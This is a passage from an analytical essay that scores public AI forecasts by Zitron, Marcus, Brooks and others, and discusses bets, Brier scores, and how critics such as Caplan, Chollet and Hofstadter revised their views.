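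Luu scored the predictions alone, partly while too tired for other work, and thinks the audit almost certainly contains several errors. After publication, a reader persuaded Luu that a prediction supposedly about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Nobody knows how representative ChatGPT's list was. Zitron did not attach percentages to his forecasts, so treating his insults as claims of near-certainty is Luu's interpretation. Luu suggests that a better audit would have several people score the predictions independently. The results for Gemini, Cursor and the three large companies depend much less on judgment, because anyone can compare them with public figures.

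In a Reddit comment that Luu reproduces, Zitron responded to people who dislike his work by calling it thorough and saying that he takes "great pains to know subjects well." The comment does not address the predictions Luu scored. Some of his supporters argue that he is early rather than wrong. That could still turn out to be true of his bubble forecast, but not of his prediction about Gemini's users, which was for the end of a particular year.

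### Forecasts without a date

In one of the posts Luu reviewed, Zitron stood by his earlier prediction but wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time." He thought it more useful to describe what the bubble's popping would involve. Luu found that Zitron then made fewer predictions with dates and more open-ended ones, and wondered whether he had changed because earlier predictions had failed.

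Zitron's stated reason has some merit. Investors can stay enthusiastic for years about companies that will never be profitable, and Marcus also found the timing impossible to predict. Describing the conditions for a collapse could make a forecast more precise. But without a deadline, readers can never say that the conditions have failed to appear.

The odds calculation used earlier for a plateau also shows the effect of a deadline. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI is a bubble, and that there is a 10% chance of a crash within two years even if AI is not a bubble. Two years then pass without a crash.

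| Chance of a crash within two years, if AI is a bubble | Belief in a bubble after two quiet years |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 10% | 90% |

If no crash comes, forecasters who expected one soon have to become much less confident, while those who expect one eventually can repeat their forecast every year with the same confidence.

An undated forecast is also more likely to look right. If technology shares have a 20% chance of falling sharply in any given year, for whatever reason, the chance of at least one sharp fall in five years is 67%. Marcus wrote that deflation might have started in March 2025 and that the bubble might have popped in November 2026. If the later date proves right, a fair account of his record should still include the earlier one.

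On November 3, 2026, Zitron wrote that Anthropic and the AI industry "face a future liquidity crisis," meaning they would run short of cash to pay their bills. He supported this with figures on slowing growth and $895 billion in spending commitments. A liquidity crisis is easier to recognize than a "bubble," but the forecast has no deadline.

### What would confirm or refute a bubble

A bubble claim is about profits, so company accounts are better evidence than a month of share prices. Landymore cites estimates that companies are spending as much as $800 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, each year's spending has to bring in about $211 billion a year after running costs. Five years of such spending would require a little over $1 trillion a year, close to the revenue that Marcus doubted generative AI would ever earn.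 Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, so the required amount would be lower, but still very large.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic alone has commitments of $900 billion in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The record offering raised roughly enough to cover that first year. The company is not profitable under standard accounting rules. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would need an annual profit of $50 billion for its shares to cost 30 times profit, which is already a generous price for a large company.

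| What happens | Effect on the bubble claim | Effect on the claim that AI has stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall by a third, then recover within months | Little either way | None |
| Laboratories default on or cancel much of the computing power they have ordered | Strong support | Little, unless they cancel because larger models are no better |
| Laboratories become profitable while paying for what they ordered | Strong evidence against | Little |
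| Cheap models match last year's best, and prices collapse | Some support, because profits suffer | Evidence against |
| New models are no better than old ones | Unclear, because demand may weaken but training costs could fall | Strong support |

Even a wave of defaults would need interpreting, because "bubble" could mean that most investors lose money, that the leading laboratories fail, or only that prices fall for a while. Critics and their opponents would have to agree on a meaning in advance. Amazon's shares, for example, lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, and for several years the peak price looked too high, but the company survived and eventually justified far higher prices.

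A testable version might be that Anthropic will default on, cancel or renegotiate at least a quarter of its $900 billion in commitments by the end of 2028. Marcus and Zitron have both cited those commitments as a reason for alarm, so they would only need to add an amount and a year.

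## Bets, dated predictions and who scores them

A forecast with an amount and a year is easier to check, but someone still has to decide whether it came true. Marcus grades his own predictions every winter, and Brooks reviews his 2018 list each January. Outsiders have also scored some of Marcus's predictions, and one outside scorer gave him less than half the marks he had given himself.

### What makes a forecast scorable

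"AI agents will disappoint" is too vague to score. It becomes a forecast when the writer adds a date and a threshold, for example that by the end of 2027 no agent will correctly file 95 out of 100 ordinary expense reports. Adding a probability shows how much the writer is risking. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who gave this forecast a 60% chance and was wrong would score 0.36, while someone who gave it 99% would score 0.98.

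The forecast also needs a judge other than the forecaster, because events rarely fit the wording exactly. Forecasters remember what they meant and may, in good faith, score the forecast by that instead of by what they wrote.

Marcus guaranteed in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter from 2022, that Tesla would not ship "level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere without human help, that year or the next. Tesla did not, so the forecast was correct on any reading and hardly needs a judge.

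### Seven predictions for 2024

On March 10, 2024, Marcus tweeted seven short predictions about AI. At the end of the year, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money." He added "a possible asterisk" for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released.

Marcus then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, to criticize the list. Habryka wrote an opposite version of each prediction, asked which version fitted the year better, and gave a score between 0 and 1.

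| Marcus's prediction | Opposite version | Habryka's score | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than seven, or more than ten | 0.35 | Habryka counted over 20; Marcus says even seven sounded high at the time |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 | Whether reasoning models count |
| Price wars | Companies rarely need to cut prices | 1 | ChatGPT's basic subscription stayed at $20 a month |
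| Very little moat for anyone | Leading companies are safe from competition | 0.8 | The same companies stayed in front |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | 1 | None |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest in US history | 0 | Whether trial projects count |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | Very low or very high profits, or a different number of winners | 0.1 | Whether Nvidia's profits count |

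The scores add up to 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for 4, but 5 would be a stretch.

The prediction about a massive advance can be read in at least four ways, and whether it counts as correct can depend on the reading. Habryka considered it plainly false because 2024 was the year of reasoning models. OpenAI previewed o1 that September and published test results for o3 in December, but it did not release anything called GPT-5 until August 2025.

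| What counts as a "massive advance" | What happened in 2024 | Result for Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| A model named GPT-5 | OpenAI released none | Right |
| A leap from larger pretraining alone | No company released one | Right |
| Any big improvement the public could use | o1 far outscored GPT-4 in science, mathematics and programming, though some users saw little gain elsewhere | Probably wrong |
| Any big improvement a company had announced | o3's results were better still | Wrong |

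Marcus defended the first reading. He said that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by disagreeing, and that he deserved credit for naming a specific yardstick. Prediction markets partly support him, because they show that he disagreed with most forecasters. In January 2024 they gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before 2025, and as late as May the median expected date was December 2024.

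However, he put GPT-5 in parentheses after a broader claim, and a second massive advance under another name would still contradict that claim. The words "or disappointing" also weaken the test, because he could have claimed success even if GPT-5 had come out. Half a point seems fair to me, since two of the four readings favor him.

 He was right about OpenAI's next big model and wrong about where the year's progress would come from.

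One reader proposed wording that would have prevented the argument: no system released in 2024 would, mainly through larger pretraining, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Marcus would clearly have won on that version, which is a claim about scaling, but his tweet sounded like a claim about capability.

Marcus called the critique uncharitable and "redolent of motivated reasoning." He has a point about the opposite versions, which sometimes don't cover the outcomes in between. If companies adopt a technology quickly but not at a record pace, neither "modest" nor "among the fastest in US history" describes the result. Marcus also argued that many companies had only run trials of the technology without adopting it.

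Marcus's case is weaker on profits. He accused Habryka of inventing a definition by including Nvidia, which sells chips to the AI laboratories. But the leading laboratories were spending more than they earned, so without Nvidia there were no modest profits to split. The prediction fails under either definition, though under Marcus's it fails because he was too optimistic.

Marcus was right about the direction of the number of models, but he set an unnecessary upper limit. "At least seven" would have earned the full point. Habryka, a reader who had followed Nvidia's production plans, recalled that people in his circle already expected dozens of such models by mid-2023, so the forecast looked timid to them even though it looked bold to Marcus's acquaintances.

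Habryka is not a neutral judge, since many people on his forum expect rapid and dangerous progress. But Marcus chose him, and inviting a likely opponent to score one's predictions is a better check than scoring them alone.

### The lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and labeled them by confidence, which was an improvement. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct, or 94%. If "high confidence" means about 90%, he should have expected roughly 15, so by his own count his confidence was well judged. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they felt 90% sure.

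Many of these predictions were safe, though. The high-confidence list that follows his *Review of past predictions* begins with the forecasts that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had just agreed on for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One reader rewrote the list as an optimist might have, saying that AGI could come as early as 2026, one system might solve up to four of the tasks in 2025, and AI might replace up to 5% of workers. The same events would make both lists come true, because most of the items only set an upper limit.

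In the same review, Marcus reported that seven predictions he had made about GPT-4 in December 2022 "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. To his credit, applying them to later models made them harder to satisfy. But readers can't tell from "largely" which predictions failed for which models.

Jessica Taylor, an outside scorer who collects AI forecasts every year, marked his forecast about the ten tasks correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. It was the only one of the 12 forecasts about 2025 she scored that she marked correct without qualification. Most of the others were too optimistic. Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected it to be writing 90% of code by September.

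AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked only one as a hit, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, a grading consistent with Marcus's verdict that agents had not become reliable that year.

Neither collection measures how well optimists predict in general. Taylor calls hers a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect a lot from AI. The Ledger seeks out the loudest predictions.

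Some of the failed forecasts were only a little early. One forecaster on Taylor's list expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score at that point was 37.2%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026. Taylor was right to mark the forecast false because it missed its deadline, but a reader who saw only the word "false" would badly misjudge how fast AI was improving.

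For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next. Taylor also records his forecast that home robots such as Tesla's Optimus would be "all demo and very little product." In September, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quoted Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Brooks knows robotics well, but he is a fellow skeptic who founded a robot company with Marcus, so he is not an independent judge of this forecast.

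### Goldblatt's 2,218 claims

In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt tried to score Marcus's whole newsletter. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, he extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts published since May 2022. He had Claude and ChatGPT compare them, in separate runs, with the evidence available on March 2, then combined the results. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that anyone could check, and did best when he pointed to specific technical faults.

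Goldblatt gave more detail in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage. The models rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. He said that the evidence was strongest against the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, and that Marcus repeated this claim more often as the contrary evidence grew. He described this pattern in a separate essay.

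If that is accurate, it resembles the escalation Staw found among his business students. But Goldblatt's comment does not show whether the wall claims grew faster than the newsletter as a whole. People may also repeat a claim because they still believe it.

The verdicts are less reliable than the precise figures make them seem. No person checked them, and Goldblatt conceded that the dataset does not record the evidence behind each one. For example, a reader found that Claude had marked a claim that Tesla's product names might cause accidents and deaths as "supported" without giving a source. Goldblatt replied that evidence for the claim existed but agreed that the dataset did not contain it.

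The ChatGPT run relied on documents from AI companies, grouped into 164 themes. The reader who raised the Tesla example also asked how a company's blog could confirm a criticism of that company. The Claude run relied on the model's assessments, so in both cases a product of the industry was used to evaluate one of the industry's critics, which could bias the results in either direction.

The bubble verdicts may also be unfair to Marcus. If he wrote that the bubble would burst but gave no date, a quiet market in March 2026 could not prove him wrong. AI shares fell sharply that autumn and then partly recovered, so the same test might have given a different result in November than in March or December.

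### Why a simple count misleads

Several readers objected that many of the "supported" claims were trivial. One reader's examples included the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Luu's audit of Zitron had excluded statements that were almost certain to come true, but Goldblatt's dataset included such statements.

A total also gives equal weight to important and minor claims. The 63 bubble claims are less than 3% of the dataset, so getting them all wrong would lower Marcus's overall score by less than three percentage points. An investor who sold everything on his advice would care mostly about those claims. One reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true statement would count for less when Marcus had used it to support a false conclusion.

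Claims also differ in difficulty, and one way to allow for this is to compare a forecaster with the crowd. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* listed odds on several related questions in September 2025. The table combines two of them with the January 2024 odds on GPT-5. Marcus's 90% confidence in each of his forecasts is an assumption.

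| Marcus's forecast | Crowd's chance that he was right | Crowd's Brier score | His score at 90% | His advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GPT-5 in 2024 | 24% | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| No system solves more than four of the ten tasks in 2025 | 72% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| No AGI by the end of 2025 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |

A simple count gives each forecast one point. Scoring them against the crowd's odds gives the GPT-5 forecast about eight times as many points as the one about the tasks, and gives the AGI forecast none. The comparison is rough, because Marcus made these forecasts months before or after the dates of the odds and never stated a probability. But it suggests that he gave himself too little credit when he listed the GPT-5 forecast alongside much easier ones.

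### The challenge to Musk

In May 2022, Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and, with Davis's help, drew up five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert
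- convert any mathematical proof in the literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus (2022) argued in Fortune, with the technology entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, that Musk's optimism had misled the public. Wadhwa and others matched the stake in Marcus's proposed bet with Musk, raising it to $500,000 within a week, and Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet through the Long Now Foundation. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the bet's tasks.

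Musk never replied, so there is no bet. Marcus's offer still matters as a public standard with a date and a threshold, though it names no judge. In June 2024 he added that a single system must manage all three tasks. This makes the challenge harder, but he labelled and dated the addition, and no system had yet met the original version. The new requirement also follows from his 2022 argument that one or two successes would not show that AI was general.

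In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against this, and the stake had grown by the time he published *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus reported that the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's representatives about the offer and got no reply. He added that he wouldn't take the bet if he were Musk, since Musk would lose if the best humans could do even one piece of intellectual work that AI could not. Marcus was right about the forecast, but winning on those terms would have shown very little about the limits of deep learning.

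On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus accused him of quietly postponing the date by two years and offered to bet another million dollars. Musk did not respond to that offer either. Marcus's complaint is fair, and it applies equally to critics who keep postponing the date of a predicted crash.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

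Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for six years, accepted a bet with Marcus. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. If AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of success to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%, which would give him an expected loss of about $16,000. Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, which reflected Brundage's. Both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity, and their reputations probably matter more to them than the money.

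A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide. Each task may use about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten separate systems would not count.

| Task | Level | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarize it without spoilers | Ordinary adult | No ruling; harder than a novel because it includes sound and pictures |
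| Answer subtle questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | No ruling; the bet sets New York Times obituaries as the standard |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Doubtful, judging by tests on a board game |
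| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No ruling; one invented case would spoil a brief |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Length is no longer the obstacle, but "bug-free" may be |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction | Best humans | Marcus cites this as something AI still cannot do |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Best humans | No ruling; depends on the judges' taste |
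| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Best humans | The Riemann proof is a candidate, but a mathematician guided it |
| Convert proofs from the literature into checkable form | Best humans | Strong progress; the test requires 20 successes out of 20 |

A system that passed all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need to pass two of the last four. The books, screenplays and discoveries must also involve little or no human help. Marcus could therefore win even if AI had improved enormously.

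Two of the tasks require near-perfect accuracy. If a model makes one mistake in every 1,000 lines of code, it will almost never write 10,000 lines without one. At one mistake in 10,000 lines, it would succeed 37% of the time, and at one in 100,000, about 90%. For the mathematics task, the two men later agreed on 20 papers that use only results in formal libraries, or close to them. A system that converts 95% of such papers correctly has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and one that converts 99% has an 82% chance.

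The video-game task may be the hardest of the tasks set at the level of an ordinary adult. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that AI models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. Their test differs from the bet's task, which uses a video game and allows help from engineers, but it measured the same ability to learn from experience.

On September 2, 2026, before OpenAI's October results and the Riemann proof, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero." He has a stake in the bet he was judging. He was also counting tasks already solved, while the panel must decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost. Under the terms, the judges should not count a task as a failure just because nobody has tried it. The lack of a demonstration therefore doesn't settle any of the ten tasks, and "approximately zero"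 looks too low for the novel and the proofs.

Unlike Marcus's earlier promise to admit he was wrong if a bigger GPT-3 could understand films and novels, the bet places no limits on how developers build the system. This is a great advantage, because he could not dismiss a success for using tools or symbols. A loss would seriously weaken the capability claim, but a win would be only weak evidence that AI had reached a plateau. Suppose he were certain to win if AI had reached a plateau and 80% likely to win if it had not. Someone who had thought a plateau was 50% likely would raise that estimate to only 56% after a win.

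Metaculus forecasters expected him to lose the Musk challenge, which Musk had ignored. In January 2025, they gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030. They put the chance at 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. They expected him to win the bet that someone had accepted. The forecasts probably differ because the Musk challenge allows two more years and requires only three successes.

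Other forecasters have used thresholds that need less judgment. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one event on a list would happen by January 1, 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives some of the events, such as a score above 80% on every task in a standard benchmark, or a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. Traders on that market gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. One of the pair commented there that they would very probably lose, because his timelines had been too long and he had not noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss. Published scores made the likely loss hard to dispute, as they did when the economist Bryan Caplan lost a bet about how well AI would do on his own exams.

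### Brooks's January scorecards

Brooks has used the same list since January 1, 2018, and plans to keep scoring it until 2050. It covers driverless cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. For each item, he gave a year by which it would happen, gave a year before which it would not, or said he would not live to see it. Some items have both kinds of year, so he can be wrong in either direction, whereas most of Marcus's forecasts fail only if AI does better than expected.

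The fixed list also prevents Brooks from dropping a subject that has become awkward. Marcus writes new predictions each year, which keeps them relevant but makes it harder to see whether he has stopped repeating one that failed. Brooks opened *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* with a former Navy test pilot's advice that nothing is as good, or as bad, as it first seems.

But Brooks scores his own predictions and gave no probabilities, and one of his most relevant forecasts shows why a date isn't enough. In 2018 he expected a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. In his January 2024 scorecard he judged that it had arrived in 2023, with ChatGPT and similar systems. Those systems are deep learning, so an outside judge could reasonably have left the question open until the end of 2027, even though language models were certainly the next big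 thing.

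## Critics who changed their minds

A forecaster may go on expecting the same thing even after a scorecard shows that the forecast failed. Someone who has really changed their mind names the earlier claim, explains what was wrong with it, and makes different forecasts afterward. Naming the claim lets readers check the change against dated statements. The explanation separates a mistake in reasoning from bad luck, and the new forecasts show whether the person's expectations changed after the admission.

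### Caplan's midterm

The economist Bryan Caplan comes closest to having changed his mind completely. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm, he wrote in *AI Bet!* that enthusiasm for AI looked "more like a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction," reasoning that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan would grade the exams himself, but Barnett could appeal to another economist.

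Two months later a reader gave GPT-4 the same midterm, and Caplan graded it 73 out of 100. An A required 60, and only three of his students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He attributed his mistake to base rates, which he wrote had "clearly failed me."

His figures show how far he moved. If each exam in 2029 had an even chance of an A, and the results were independent, the AI would get at least five As out of six about 11% of the time. Caplan would therefore have been roughly 89% sure of winning. After grading GPT-4, he put his chance at 10% to 15%. (He wrote down the expected grades only after seeing the result, so they may not match what he believed in January.)

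A reader of the January post had already pointed out the weakness in his method. Someone who applies the 95% rule to every invention will usually be right, but will miss every technology that changes the world until it is too obvious to ignore. A base rate is a reasonable starting point, but the estimate must be open to change from evidence about the particular technology.

Caplan first suspected that his blog post had entered GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that it had not, and he then tested the model on an exam that could not have been in that data. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave it 74 points, when 50 was enough for an A. This was much better than continuing to suspect a leak, because the new exam could have confirmed the suspicion.

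He did not concede the bet that March, and it runs until 2029, but he had effectively lost. In early 2025, the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put his chance of winning at 7%.

Caplan changed his view of what AI can do, and said GPT-4 had made him think it much more likely that the next version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could illustrate his graphic novel. He remained skeptical about larger effects. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a later bet in which he pays $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, and wins $1,000 otherwise. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if his chance of winning is about 83%. Output would have to grow by about 7% a year for two decades to quadruple, so a person could accept GPT-4's midterm results and still take Caplan's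 side.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he scoffed at the idea that AI would cause human extinction but granted that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. This was a narrow change of mind, though the claim he had got wrong was also narrow.

### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

Chollet also had a test ready before the result came in. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy. Because each puzzle has its own rule, a program gains little from memorizing others.

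Language models did badly on ARC for years, which supported Chollet's view in mid-2024 that they could not lead to AGI. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On December 20, 2024, he announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Willison quotes him calling the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and adding that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

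Chollet, whose test had been strong evidence for the other side, changed his view promptly and publicly. But he wrote that everybody's intuition needed updating, without singling out a forecast of his own. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed, but this makes the comparison with earlier models less even. The extra computation was also expensive for the improvement it brought, since using 172 times as much roughly halved the share of puzzles o3 got wrong.

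The Decoder reports that his explanation, given in 2025, was a shift toward "test-time adaptation," in which a system adjusts itself to a new problem while working on it. He became more optimistic about models that reason at length but still thought that making models bigger was not enough, a claim that o3 had not contradicted. In the summary of a talk that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization."

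Chollet then made harder tests. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that o3 scored only 1% to 2% on the second version of ARC, which requires solvers to combine several rules. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54%. A third version, released in March 2026, places AI agents in simple games that they have to figure out for themselves. Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* says people can master the test but most AI systems cannot. Chollet presents this gap as evidence that the models still struggle with unfamiliar situations.

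He announced that o3 had done well on the old test before he presented the new one, so replacing the beaten test was not moving the goalposts. But he looks for puzzles that people can solve and current AI cannot, so each new version will start with low scores however much the models have improved. The speed at which those scores rise is therefore better evidence of progress than the starting scores.

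Chollet announced o3's success shortly before launching a company that pursues an alternative to large language models. But he also had a reason to publicize the result, because it brought attention to his test.

### Kambhampati's planning tests

In February 2024, Kambhampati argued that LLMs cannot plan by themselves. His group tested this with PlanBench, a set of planning problems it first released in 2022. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the moves with misleading words such as "attack" and "feast." The problem is otherwise identical, so a system that works out the consequences of each move should be able to solve both.

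OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Within days, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati published the results of the same tests in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model).

| Task | Best ordinary LLM | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | Under 5% | 52.8% |
| Longer Blocksworld problems, needing 20 to 40 moves | Not reported | 23.6% |
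| Recognizing that a Blocksworld problem has no solution | Not reported | 27% |

The first two rows support both halves of the title. Ordinary models did well only when the problem used familiar words, which suggests that they relied heavily on examples they had seen. The reasoning model, o1, solved more than half of the disguised problems, and the paper called its performance a "quantum improvement." The paper also reported that o1 was expensive and unreliable on long problems, while a conventional planning program solved every standard problem in a fraction of a second.

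Kambhampati cited his earlier claim and clearly reported the contrary result, but he did not say he had been wrong. He treated o1 as a new kind of system. This is partly fair, because his February paper was about standard LLMs, and OpenAI had added reinforcement learning and long reasoning before each answer. But o1 still produced its answers one token at a time, as an LLM does, and someone who had read only the slogan "LLMs can't plan" would reasonably have expected it to fail.

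His practical advice changed less. That October his group paired o1 with an external program that checked its plans, as he had recommended for earlier models, and got better results than o1 achieved alone. The checker also guarantees that any plan it accepts is valid, which a more accurate model cannot do by itself. These scores are two years old, so they show how he responded to a surprise but are weak evidence of how well models plan in late 2026.

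### Hofstadter's private and public views

Douglas Hofstadter had much more of his life's work at stake than Caplan did. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning 1979 book about how a mind can arise from simple parts. He and a colleague asked GPT-3 deliberately absurd questions, which he described in a June 2022 essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 gave a world record for walking across the English Channel and said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and wrote that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes." He also wrote that machine consciousness was "at least decades away," but asked readers not to hold him to that.

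A year later, in Amy Jo Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview posted in June 2023, Hofstadter said that some of his deepest beliefs about the world were collapsing, which he called "a very traumatic experience." He had once thought it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near the human mind. Now part of him expected AI to eclipse people in five years and part of him in 20, though he said he had no real way of knowing.

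He gave Kim two reasons for his mistake. He had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he had kept the impression that computers were rigid. He had also believed that deep thought needed loops, in which signals return to where they started. The networks behind LLMs pass signals in one direction only, and he would never have expected much from them. (Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the interview replied that a language model reads its own earlier words before producing the next one, which is a loop of a kind.)

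He also rejected the view that everything a chatbot writes is meaningless. He argued that symbols acquire meaning when they follow events in the world consistently over a long time, and he thought the newest systems increasingly did this. This view is hard to reconcile with the tone of his 2022 essay, which he did not mention, though he could still hold that GPT-3 had no concepts and that GPT-4 had some.

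Hofstadter therefore shows all three marks, although he named a general belief about machines rather than the article many people had quoted. He still doubted that the systems were reliable. In a statement reproduced in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities. A person can warn against trusting what a machine writes today and also fear that it will soon be more intelligent than people.

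Hofstadter's change of mind was also less sudden than it looked. In the LessWrong discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the writer Gwern points to a 2019 book by Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student. According to the book, Hofstadter had told a group of Google engineers years earlier that he was "terrified" by the progress of AI. Gwern traces Hofstadter's worries back to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Hofstadter had expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue's win proved him wrong.

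If Gwern is right, then for about a decade Hofstadter's published articles gave readers a much calmer picture than his friends had. Nothing suggests that he was protecting his income or following, though one would expect such a gap from a critic who was managing an audience. He may have been undecided between two views and used his articles to argue for the one he hoped was true.

### Partial admissions by Marcus

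Marcus made his clearest concession about capability in February 2025, when he wrote that it was "fair to say" his 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research might work. In the same sentence, he judged that "the paper was bang on" in most other respects.

This meets the first mark, because he named the essay and something it had missed. He did not explain why he had missed it, and he did not revise any forecast in the post as a result. He could have asked whether he had underestimated reinforcement learning or the value of letting a model search the web, and then what else those methods might do. He also wrote that he had published the essay "too soon," but he meant only that the world was not ready to hear him.

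His account of the essay's forecasts was partly careful. He acknowledged that there had been "one more huge advance" since he wrote it, that he had been agnostic about how many more leaps would follow, and that the essay had not predicted exactly one. But he then called what had happened "broadly consistent" with its warnings. Because he had not committed to a number, no leaps or three would have been equally consistent with the essay, so it deserves little credit for there having been one.

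Marcus made a fuller admission in November 2026, when he conceded that he had misjudged how long the financial bubble would last, gave a reason, and warned that he might be wrong again. This admission shows all three marks to some degree, although he had also been cautious about timing before.

Marcus made no such update when he responded to the Riemann proof nine days later. He praised the result, then concluded that current AI was still not trustworthy enough for many applications or profitable enough to justify the investment. The proof did not bear directly on either point. He did not revisit what he had written about how well AI systems reason, to which the proof was relevant.

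### LeCun and Mitchell in 2026

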